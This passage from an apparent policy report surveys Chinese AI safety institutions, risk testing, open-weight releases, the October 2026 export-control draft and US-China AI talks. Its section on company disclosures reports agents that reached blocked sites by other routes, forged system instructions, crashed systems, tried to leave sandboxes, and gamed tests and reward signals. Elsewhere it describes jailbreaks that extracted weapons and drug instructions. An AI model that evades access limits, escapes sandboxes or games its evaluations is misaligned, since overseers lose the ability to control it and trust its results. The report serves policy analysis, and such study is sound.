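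Some researchers also try to persuade the Communist Party directly. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute under Beijing's city government, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until they can guarantee control over it. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute think tank, points out that this position could conflict with commercial pressures, since Tang Jie of Z.ai has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals.

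### Why independent groups have so little money

In the United States and Britain, donors fund many small non-profits that work on AI safety. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give the field between $250 million and $600 million a year, and finds almost no independent funding in China.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations for all causes in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 percent of the Chinese total, and donors tend to favour causes the state already approves of, such as health and education. Foreign money is hard to bring in because a 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee them.

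ChinaTalk concludes that a lack of funding holds the field back more than a lack of concern. This explanation is persuasive for independent groups and young researchers, who have few paid positions to apply for. It is less persuasive for Alibaba or ByteDance, which could easily afford to test their models and publish the results.

Relying on the state also affects which questions people study. A state laboratory has to fit safety in among its other duties, while a small non-profit can spend years on a risk that officials consider far-fetched. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the party's political goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. This could discourage them from publishing findings that embarrass the government, though it doesn't make their technical results wrong.

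### A safety institute without a laboratory

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Britain's AISI does test such models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

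CnAISDA has no budget or staff of its own and draws on people who already work at Tsinghua University, the state think tank CAICT and other institutions. Singer and colleagues think this structure let the government avoid choosing among rival organisations. The members include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

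These people can explain foreign concerns to senior officials, which a technical agency might find harder. But to run a joint experiment, AISI would probably need to work with one of CnAISDA's member institutions.

### Red and yellow lines

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. It covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

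For each risk, an assessor considers where people will use the model, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible. Test results then place the model in one of three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend work on it.

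American companies' safety frameworks also set precautions for particular levels of model ability. But a company like OpenAI writes its framework for its own products, while the Shanghai framework does not bind DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba.

### What Chinese tests have found

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 developers, including American ones. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes it as the first Chinese platform of its kind to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform covers hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

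The platform's risk index rises with a model's dangerous abilities and falls with better safeguards. As a simplified example, suppose the index were the share of dangerous tasks a model can do, multiplied by the share of harmful requests it fails to refuse. A model that can do 80 percent of the tasks and fails to refuse 10 percent of the requests would score 0.08. So would a model that can do 20 percent of the tasks and fails to refuse 40 percent of the requests.

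Those two models would not be equally dangerous if their weights were open, because users could remove the refusals and the first model could still do four times as many dangerous tasks as the second. A combined index is therefore more useful for closed models than for the open ones that most Chinese developers release.

The first results, in late 2025, showed that the index had risen sharply over the previous year in all four areas. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while safety against loss of control stagnated. One possible reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a dangerous question, but have no comparably simple way to stop an agent from deceiving them.

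Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise could come from changes to the platform, so the models may not have become several times more dangerous.

Concordia AI is both a main source on Chinese AI safety and a participant in it. It co-wrote the Shanghai framework and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, and journalists quote its experts on whether Chinese practice is improving. It has some interest in showing that the field is growing and worth working with. Its finding on loss of control is more credible because it is unflattering, but independent researchers would still need to check the scores.

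In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. According to Concordia AI's summary, testers without expert knowledge who asked for attack code in plain language got working code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models resisted requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes only 53.7 percent of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

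Ding (2026) points out in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that CAICT kept most of the results of its AI safety evaluations anonymous. Customers therefore can't use them to choose a safer model, and the developers of the worst models avoid embarrassment. Ding also reports CAICT's finding that one Chinese reasoning model, also unnamed, produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to manipulate it.

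Some reassuring Chinese results have quickly become outdated. In late 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two other institutions tested seven frontier models on simulated cyberattacks, using a benchmark called PACEbench. The models managed some simple attacks but did much worse on networks of several machines, and none got past a real defence such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a full attack on a simulated company network in the British and American tests.

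### How easily do the safeguards fail?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a question it should refuse. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that the group used a simple, years-old jailbreak to get dangerous instructions about weapons and drugs from DeepSeek and Alibaba chatbots in about five minutes. OpenAI had closed the loophole long before, and it terminated the group's accounts after a single attempt.

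This was an informal test of a few models, but its results are consistent with DeepSeek's own figures, which show a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said an additional "risk control system" solved the problem, but the group got its results on DeepSeek's website, where that system was presumably running. *AI Under Heaven—01*, the first issue of Colville's newsletter, covers a British assessment from July 2026 that also found DeepSeek's safeguards against cyber misuse weak.

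The compulsory review of Chinese chatbots does not prevent this, because a model can refuse nearly all forbidden questions when asked directly and still answer them when jailbroken.

### What companies tell the public

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for published safety results for 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found results for 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available at or before launch.

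The percentage makes disclosure look somewhat worse than it is, because SemiAnalysis counted different sizes and versions of a model separately. A company that published results for its main model but not for nine smaller versions would score 10 percent. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, and companies may run tests they don't publish.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* said in December 2025 that the company did not appear to have tested its V3.2 model for safety before release. DeepSeek says in a general document that it evaluates its models and has people try to attack them, according to the news site Arab48. Both reports may be true, since a general statement doesn't show how a particular model performed.

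SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer has released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. This finding does not depend on how SemiAnalysis counts models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports, often called system cards, for some of their major models.

Chinese companies have been more open about agents that misbehave in training. The usual cause is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Colville collected what the companies had disclosed in 2026:

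| Developer | Disclosed behaviour |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | A model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after being denied access, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down internal systems |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed company systems during training |
| Xiaomi and Z.ai | Agents used the network access they had to look for answers outside the test |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8 tried to leave its sandbox, an isolated test environment; Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more inclined to |
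| MiniMax | Models gamed mathematical proofs and chatbot training; nothing disclosed about sandboxes |

These disclosures show that several Chinese companies already see milder versions of the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face. This weakens an argument by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, who wonders in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks that worry American developers. He suggests that Chinese companies may have to speed up before they "also feel the risks".

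Colville found no evidence that a Chinese model had broken out of a properly configured sandbox. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, carried a report that Kimi K3 had bypassed a testing sandbox from Britain's AISI in August. Colville describes what seems to be the same test, by the American start-up Frontier Security, and says the sandbox was misconfigured and let the model reach certain websites. K3 still looked for answers where it shouldn't have, but it didn't have to get past a working barrier to do so.

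If a Chinese model caused a serious accident, the public might not hear about it. Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. US federal law has no general duty of public disclosure either. But Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause, and Colville thinks a Chinese victim would be less likely to go public.

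### Have voluntary promises changed any release?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments. Carnegie researcher Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between these companies and American developers. Few of the signatories have since said publicly what test results would make them delay or cancel a model.

A frontier safety framework is supposed to explain how a company will handle catastrophic risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 companies that had published one by late 2025. Most were American, and none came from mainland China. Z.ai was not on the list, even though it had promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one.

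A company can have a framework without being careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai had all spoken openly about existential risk, but none of the companies had turned this into quantitative safety plans. The American companies have at least published rules that outsiders can hold them to.

Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks of safety evaluation and "hardening", according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The model's hacking skills had improved faster than the company expected. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*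 (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

Z.ai announced the length of the delay in advance and then released the weights on schedule. The pause gave it time to make improvements, but there is no sign that a bad test result would have stopped the release. Z.ai kept some control through the licence, which requires certain large hosting companies to pass Z.ai's security review (IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026)), but someone who plans to attack a hospital is unlikely to comply with the licence.

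Z.ai had also set up a public ledger of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then took it down. It now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

Moonshot made a more substantial change in October, when it removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It therefore failed twice as often. But K3.1 Pro still scored higher than its predecessor, and nobody outside Moonshot has verified the results.

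Moonshot may not have acted voluntarily. A week earlier, the Chinese government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data and trained a model in a week, but it may have expected the proposal.

ByteDance's reported new department for AI data and safety is weaker evidence of change, because none of its reported tasks is specific to catastrophic risk. It ranks alongside the company's main AI research unit, but TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes its work as finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data.

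Two Chinese companies have thus voluntarily changed important releases, one by altering the timing and the other by altering the contents, but neither tied its decision to the 2024 commitments. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". As long as Chinese models trail American ones by several months, that standard would rarely stop a release, even of a model that gave the public far better hacking tools than it had before.

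## What follows from China releasing its best models openly?

Once a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, governments, researchers and small companies around the world can use the model without asking permission. Criminals can too, and neither the developer nor the Chinese government can withdraw the published weights. In October 2026 Beijing proposed adding advanced AI models to its export control list, but under the draft most open releases could continue with an automatic licence.

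### Why Chinese developers publish weights

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024, then changed course after DeepSeek won worldwide attention with R1. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, quote Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, who said the company realised it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from partnerships and its API, the paid connection through which customers use a model on the developer's servers. Trust mattered too. Li said American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company is Chinese, but they can run a published model on their own machines.

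Chip shortages give start-ups another reason to release their models openly. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that start-ups struggle to serve their users while also training the next model. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's compute, which is lower than most outside estimates. If start-ups publish the weights, other companies can supply the computing power, and Moonshot and Alibaba have asked these hosts for a share of the revenue. Chinese chipmakers also benefit, because having a model's weights lets them adapt their hardware and software to it.

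Companies that have more servers and sell other products are less committed to openness. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, published the weights of Qwen 3.8, and then withheld those of its latest flagship in November. Chinese media had reported in January that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish full weights while its managers cared more about API revenue.

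The state has its own reasons to encourage open weights. Chinese ministries, banks and military units can run a published model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut them off. Some scholars also expect diplomatic benefits. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries given Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. That seems optimistic, since a developer in Nairobi can download Qwen without following Chinese standards.

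### How widely people use them

Downloads of Chinese open models passed those of American ones for the first time in 2025, according to Cheung and Wang, who cite RAND and MIT Technology Review. They also cite a March 2026 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. According to the report, Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, more than from any other model family.

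Both figures probably exaggerate real use, because automated systems can download the same file many times and a derived model may have no users. National AI projects are better evidence of dependence. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, uses Qwen as its base. Rakuten AI 3.0, which the Japanese government partly funded, uses DeepSeek V3. People discovered this only by inspecting the model's configuration files.

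### What an open release does to governance

After an open release, the developer can no longer suspend a dangerous customer or fix a weak safeguard for every user at once. A safeguard is more likely to last if the developer keeps dangerous material out of the training data, as Moonshot did with some cyber data. Removing the model's refusals doesn't give it skills it never learned, though someone with enough data and computing power could try to train the model in them.

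Hackers are already using these models. CrowdStrike, an American security company, said in October that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Hackers can also misuse closed models, so the attacks alone don't show how much difference the open weights made.

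If the most dangerous abilities appear first in closed American models, the capability lag is roughly how long defenders have before anyone can download a similar model. Britain's AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. At that rate, if an American company released a much better hacking model on 1 January, a comparable open model would arrive between 1 May and 1 August.

Suppose also that software makers need two months to find and fix the flaws that the new model can exploit, and that hospitals install updates every three months. The last hospital would be safe on 1 June. With a seven-month lag, it would have two months to spare, but with a four-month lag it would be exposed for a month. A two-week delay like the one Z.ai imposed on GLM-5.3's weights would halve that exposure. If the American company gave software makers the model two months before its release, the last hospital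 would be safe a month before the open model arrived, even with the four-month lag.

The real window may be shorter, because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3, for example, could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks. Some hospital equipment also never receives updates.

A lag of a few months helps much less against biological weapons, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus, and developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than the lag.

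### How Beijing's position moved

In January 2025 China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, condemned the American AI Diffusion Rule as a misuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). The rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models as well as chips. The ministry was discussing export controls of its own eighteen months later.

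Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, both open and closed. Two of the three said the limits might apply only to future models (Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*). Officials also discussed restricting the funding of AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak AI technology (RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026)).

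Chinese scholars had already proposed regulating models in tiers according to their risk. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file paperwork. Frontier models would face security reviews and export controls, and developers would generally not publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted to ban the publication of any weights that could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the public.

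Xi's speech in Shanghai that month encouraged open source, and some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in its favour. Webster disagrees, because Xi also asked for AI to stay secure and controllable. He thinks officials have not decided how to balance openness with security and control, and have allowed open releases partly because China is behind. If a new AI ability proves disastrous, Americans will probably encounter it first, which would give Beijing time to stop the next Chinese release. He doubts that Beijing would ban open releases out of fear of dissidents, since running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware and the authorities already watch the platforms where dissidents would have to organise.

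### What the October draft covers

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their proposal, Announcement No. 48, on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, including 23 in AI. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

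The banned group includes AI that is very good at generating malicious code or evading defences, models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and advanced agents for military or core government systems. The restricted group includes tools for finding software flaws, AI chip designs, technology for large computing clusters, and the weights and source code of frontier models.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a frontier model falls under the controls if it meets any one of three tests. The first is training that used at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold also found in California's AI safety law. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, and the largest used only about a fifth as much. The second is a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had reached by October, including Kimi K3. The third is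 ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety, number of uses or training efficiency.

The size test matters because large Chinese models often use only some of their parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for every token, or piece of text. One Qwen model has 2.4 trillion parameters and, judging by its name, uses 95 billion at once. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, compared with about 7 trillion if it used all its parameters every time.

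The need for a licence also depends on how the model leaves China. MOFCOM's published answers to reporters distinguish these cases for restricted models:

| What the developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
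| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The draft controls would not apply to weights that are already public, but they would apply to new open releases of restricted models. Concordia AI's 29 October brief described the draft in its headline as "not the end of open weight". MOFCOM says companies will essentially be able to export as soon as they report, under an automatic licence. This licence would not help a developer whose model fell into the banned group.

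Nobody knows yet how automatic the licences will be. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that China has no established procedure for granting automatic licences for technology, and that those for imported goods usually take ten working days. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. Colville thinks DeepInfer might have needed a licence under the draft, because it speeds up the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

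The public consultation closed on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the changes as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they sell any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or let a foreign owner take control of them. The rule on foreign control would cover another case like Manus. ChinaTalk suggests that the registration form may also cover open releases, since it includes a question about exports made without a contract.

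Because the controls will not apply to public weights, the delay gives developers a perverse incentive to publish their largest models before the final version takes effect.

### Safety or leverage?

MOFCOM says it wants to keep attack tools away from "non-state actors" and other malicious users. The ban on AI that generates malicious code fits this aim, and Chinese companies have responded to the risk. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, much as Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld its newest weights, but this is harder to attribute to the draft because months earlier it had also withheld the weights of Qwen 3.6, probably for business reasons.

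Other parts of the draft look more like economic policy. *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in the Indian Express, points out that a method for combining different companies' chips in one training run carries no misuse risk but helps China get around American controls. It also argues that foreigners depend on the provider if they use a Chinese API, but not if they have the weights. A commentary in HK01 welcomes the list as protection for China's core assets and as a bargaining chip against the United States.

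Both motives are probably real. A top-ten place for training efficiency is a good indicator of a model's commercial value but a very poor one of whether it can attack a power station. But a government interested only in leverage would have less reason to ban malicious code generators outright, because it could demand concessions in return for export licences.

### What the United States has tried

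The American government has had less success controlling models than chips. The AI Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for closed weights never took effect, and it would not have applied to published weights.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A Shenzhen trade bulletin reported the order on 22 June, and its 6 July edition reported that the department had withdrawn it. The order restricted the use of closed models, which the Chinese draft would still allow foreigners to use. The draft would instead require a licence to transfer model weights, which Anthropic does not publish. Each government tried to control the way its own companies' best models usually reach foreign users.

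Kimi K3 then prompted a debate in Washington over whether to restrict Chinese models. Cheung and Wang report that by July the proposals included banning open-weight models from certain countries and requiring labels showing where a model came from. Sun writes in Lawfare that the main American tools are trade blacklists, financial sanctions and criminal prosecutions, all designed to restrict what goes into Chinese AI.

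A ban could keep Chinese models out of government offices and large American companies, which may be worthwhile if the models contain hidden flaws. It would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download the weights. A model's origin is also not always obvious, as Rakuten's case shows. Financial sanctions could hurt a developer badly enough to affect its next release, but they could not withdraw models it had already released.

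### Access and misuse

Countries without frontier developers can use open weights to adapt a strong model to local languages and laws. Shivam (2026) adds in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies can keep their data in-house and control their costs. Outside researchers can also test the models without relying on the developers.

Few of the poorest users can afford the hardware to run the largest models, so they gain mostly from smaller versions and from competition between hosting companies, which lowers prices. Open weights let users keep a model they already have but don't guarantee access to later ones. MOFCOM has promised easier technology exports to members of WAICO, the intergovernmental AI body based in Shanghai, so countries outside it might wait longer for some future technology. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its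 open AI (yet)*, thinks a cut-off could be even more devastating for foreign start-ups and research institutions than for the Chinese AI industry.

The main argument that misuse is manageable also rests on hardware costs. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to threaten China's security with these models, and that the United States already has better ones. The point about computing power may be true of an attack that needs thousands of agents, but it is much less convincing for a single attack, which AISI could simulate very cheaply with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Criminals can rent a server or use a careless host instead of buying a data centre.

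Most open releases add little to what anyone can already download, and the case for openness is strongest for these models. It is weakest for the first open model that makes a serious attack much easier, which developers can hold back or delay while still releasing their other models openly. If the danger is hacking, a few months' delay could prevent real harm, though it would also deprive smaller defenders of a useful tool. If the danger is biological weapons, the possible harm is so large that a developer should have to show that its model gives novices little help before publishing the weights.

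### Non-proliferation without a treaty?

Non-proliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more countries or groups. The United States and China might limit this spread to some extent without an agreement, because both would suffer if criminals obtained better weapons.

When a developer publishes a dangerous model, its country may gain trade and influence but also suffer attacks that use the model. If the harm would outweigh the benefit, the American and Chinese governments would each rather withhold their country's models as long as the other does the same. But once one country has published such a model, the other prevents little harm by withholding an equivalent one, and gives up the benefit. Both could therefore keep withholding models without a treaty, but a single release could end this restraint. While the best American models stay closed, that release is most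 likely to come from a Chinese developer.

There are some signs of common ground. MOFCOM said in October that it wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and getting out of control. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a state media commentary, blames risks on the "uncontrolled and unregulated proliferation of cutting-edge technologies." American companies have meanwhile limited access to their most capable hacking models.

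The actual rules fall well short of non-proliferation. Officials learn of a release through an automatic licence, which is not meant to stop it. The United States has withdrawn its order on Anthropic's models and has no controls on published weights. Developers in other countries could also publish a dangerous model, and more will be able to as training becomes cheaper.

The draft's largest gap is in biology. It would ban some exports of pathogen technology, but none of the AI categories that Colville lists depends on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. A restricted model with that ability could still get an automatic licence for open release. The final catalogue would come closer to non-proliferation if developers had to show through testing that a model lacks this ability before MOFCOM issued the licence.

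## What have the US and Chinese governments agreed about AI?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, that officials should hold talks on AI, and that the two countries should have a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. None of these agreements is legally binding, and the two sides have described some of them differently. The governments have not agreed to restrict open-weight models or to limit AI development in any other way.

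| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between governments, with no stated agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | The talks are the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The talks are the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
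| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military decisions; "joint guardrails" will follow | Xi called for both countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials first gave the idea a "cold shoulder", partly because they resented the export controls. They accepted the idea once they saw that talking had little downside for them.

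American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese one, with support from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state planner, and the science and industry ministries. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks, while China seemed to see the talks, like earlier climate talks, as part of a wider effort to steady the relationship.

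Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says more bluntly that the talks stalled because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. This is an American view, but it fits what Gewirtz remembers of Beijing's complaints.

One modest agreement followed the talks. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so both clearly accepted it.

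The promise is narrow and does not stop either country from using AI to detect missile launches or advise a leader. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning from an AI system would still formally be in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He would prefer that the two countries agree on detailed red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

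### Beijing, May 2026

The second Trump administration at first had no interest in such talks, and Vice President JD Vance openly mocked the idea of AI safety. Gewirtz attributes its later interest to Anthropic's briefings on Mythos, which convinced officials that dangerous hacking abilities already existed.

Chinese officials changed their minds about Mythos too. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee says they at first suspected it was American hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China, and leave Chinese telecom and logistics networks exposed.

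Trump and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they aimed to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the dialogue in a statement on gov.cn on 19 May, but did not publicly agree to Bessent's aim. He did not mention non-state actors, and spoke of promoting the development of AI as well as improving its governance.

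Bessent said talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by about mid-July, but they had not started by then. In July, Reuters reported that the two sides were planning talks for September with Bessent leading the American delegation, citing five unnamed sources, according to Quartz (2026).

The choice of Bessent matters because he also negotiates on trade. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, says that the trade teams now coordinate the AI talks and expects the agenda to lean towards export controls. Trade officials meet often, unlike the diplomats in 2024, but they can also make concessions on one subject in return for gains on another. Singer argues that Washington should reject any deal that offers chips in return for safety commitments. If Chinese negotiators still want such a deal, the new talks could stall for the same reason as the old ones.

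### Washington, September 2026

Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet on the summit with Xi. It announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), with the next meeting by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Bessent had worked on the channel with Chinese officials during the weekend before Xi's visit (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

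The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported, and Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence". Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" two months later.

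Using two names for the same talks does little harm as long as officials know what both refer to, but a written agreement would need more careful wording. If "super intelligence" meant, as it usually does, a machine far beyond human ability, an incident channel for it would not cover the attack on Hugging Face or any other incident so far.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, with trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs also on the agenda. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him giving two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and another that neither country should start a "major military operation" unless a human is involved.

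The two versions differ greatly. Using a drone that picks its own target during a battle would violate the first, but it might comply with the second if a general had ordered the battle. Neither version defines "involved". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in five minutes is involved but has little control over the decisions.

The Chinese summary in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) does not confirm Bessent's account and does not mention military decisions. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports, based on the Chinese readout, that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, but Xinhua's English text attributes the sentence on AI to Xi alone. Xinhua's text presents only an action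 plan for "strategic stability" as a joint decision.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined the two leaders later that day. In their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement does not mention AI, although it was an obvious place for Russia to join the 2024 promise.

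Bessent may still be right that the leaders agreed when they met. A promise about human involvement would be consistent with Xi's remark. But China can easily deny or reinterpret a commitment that only an American official has described, so it is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement.

Trump made a broader claim at a press conference on 20 November, saying that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he had told other Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The two positions are compatible if Trump accepts rules he makes with Xi but rejects rules from an international body.

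He also said "whoever wins SI wins". Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), concludes that Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

### Has a formal round taken place?

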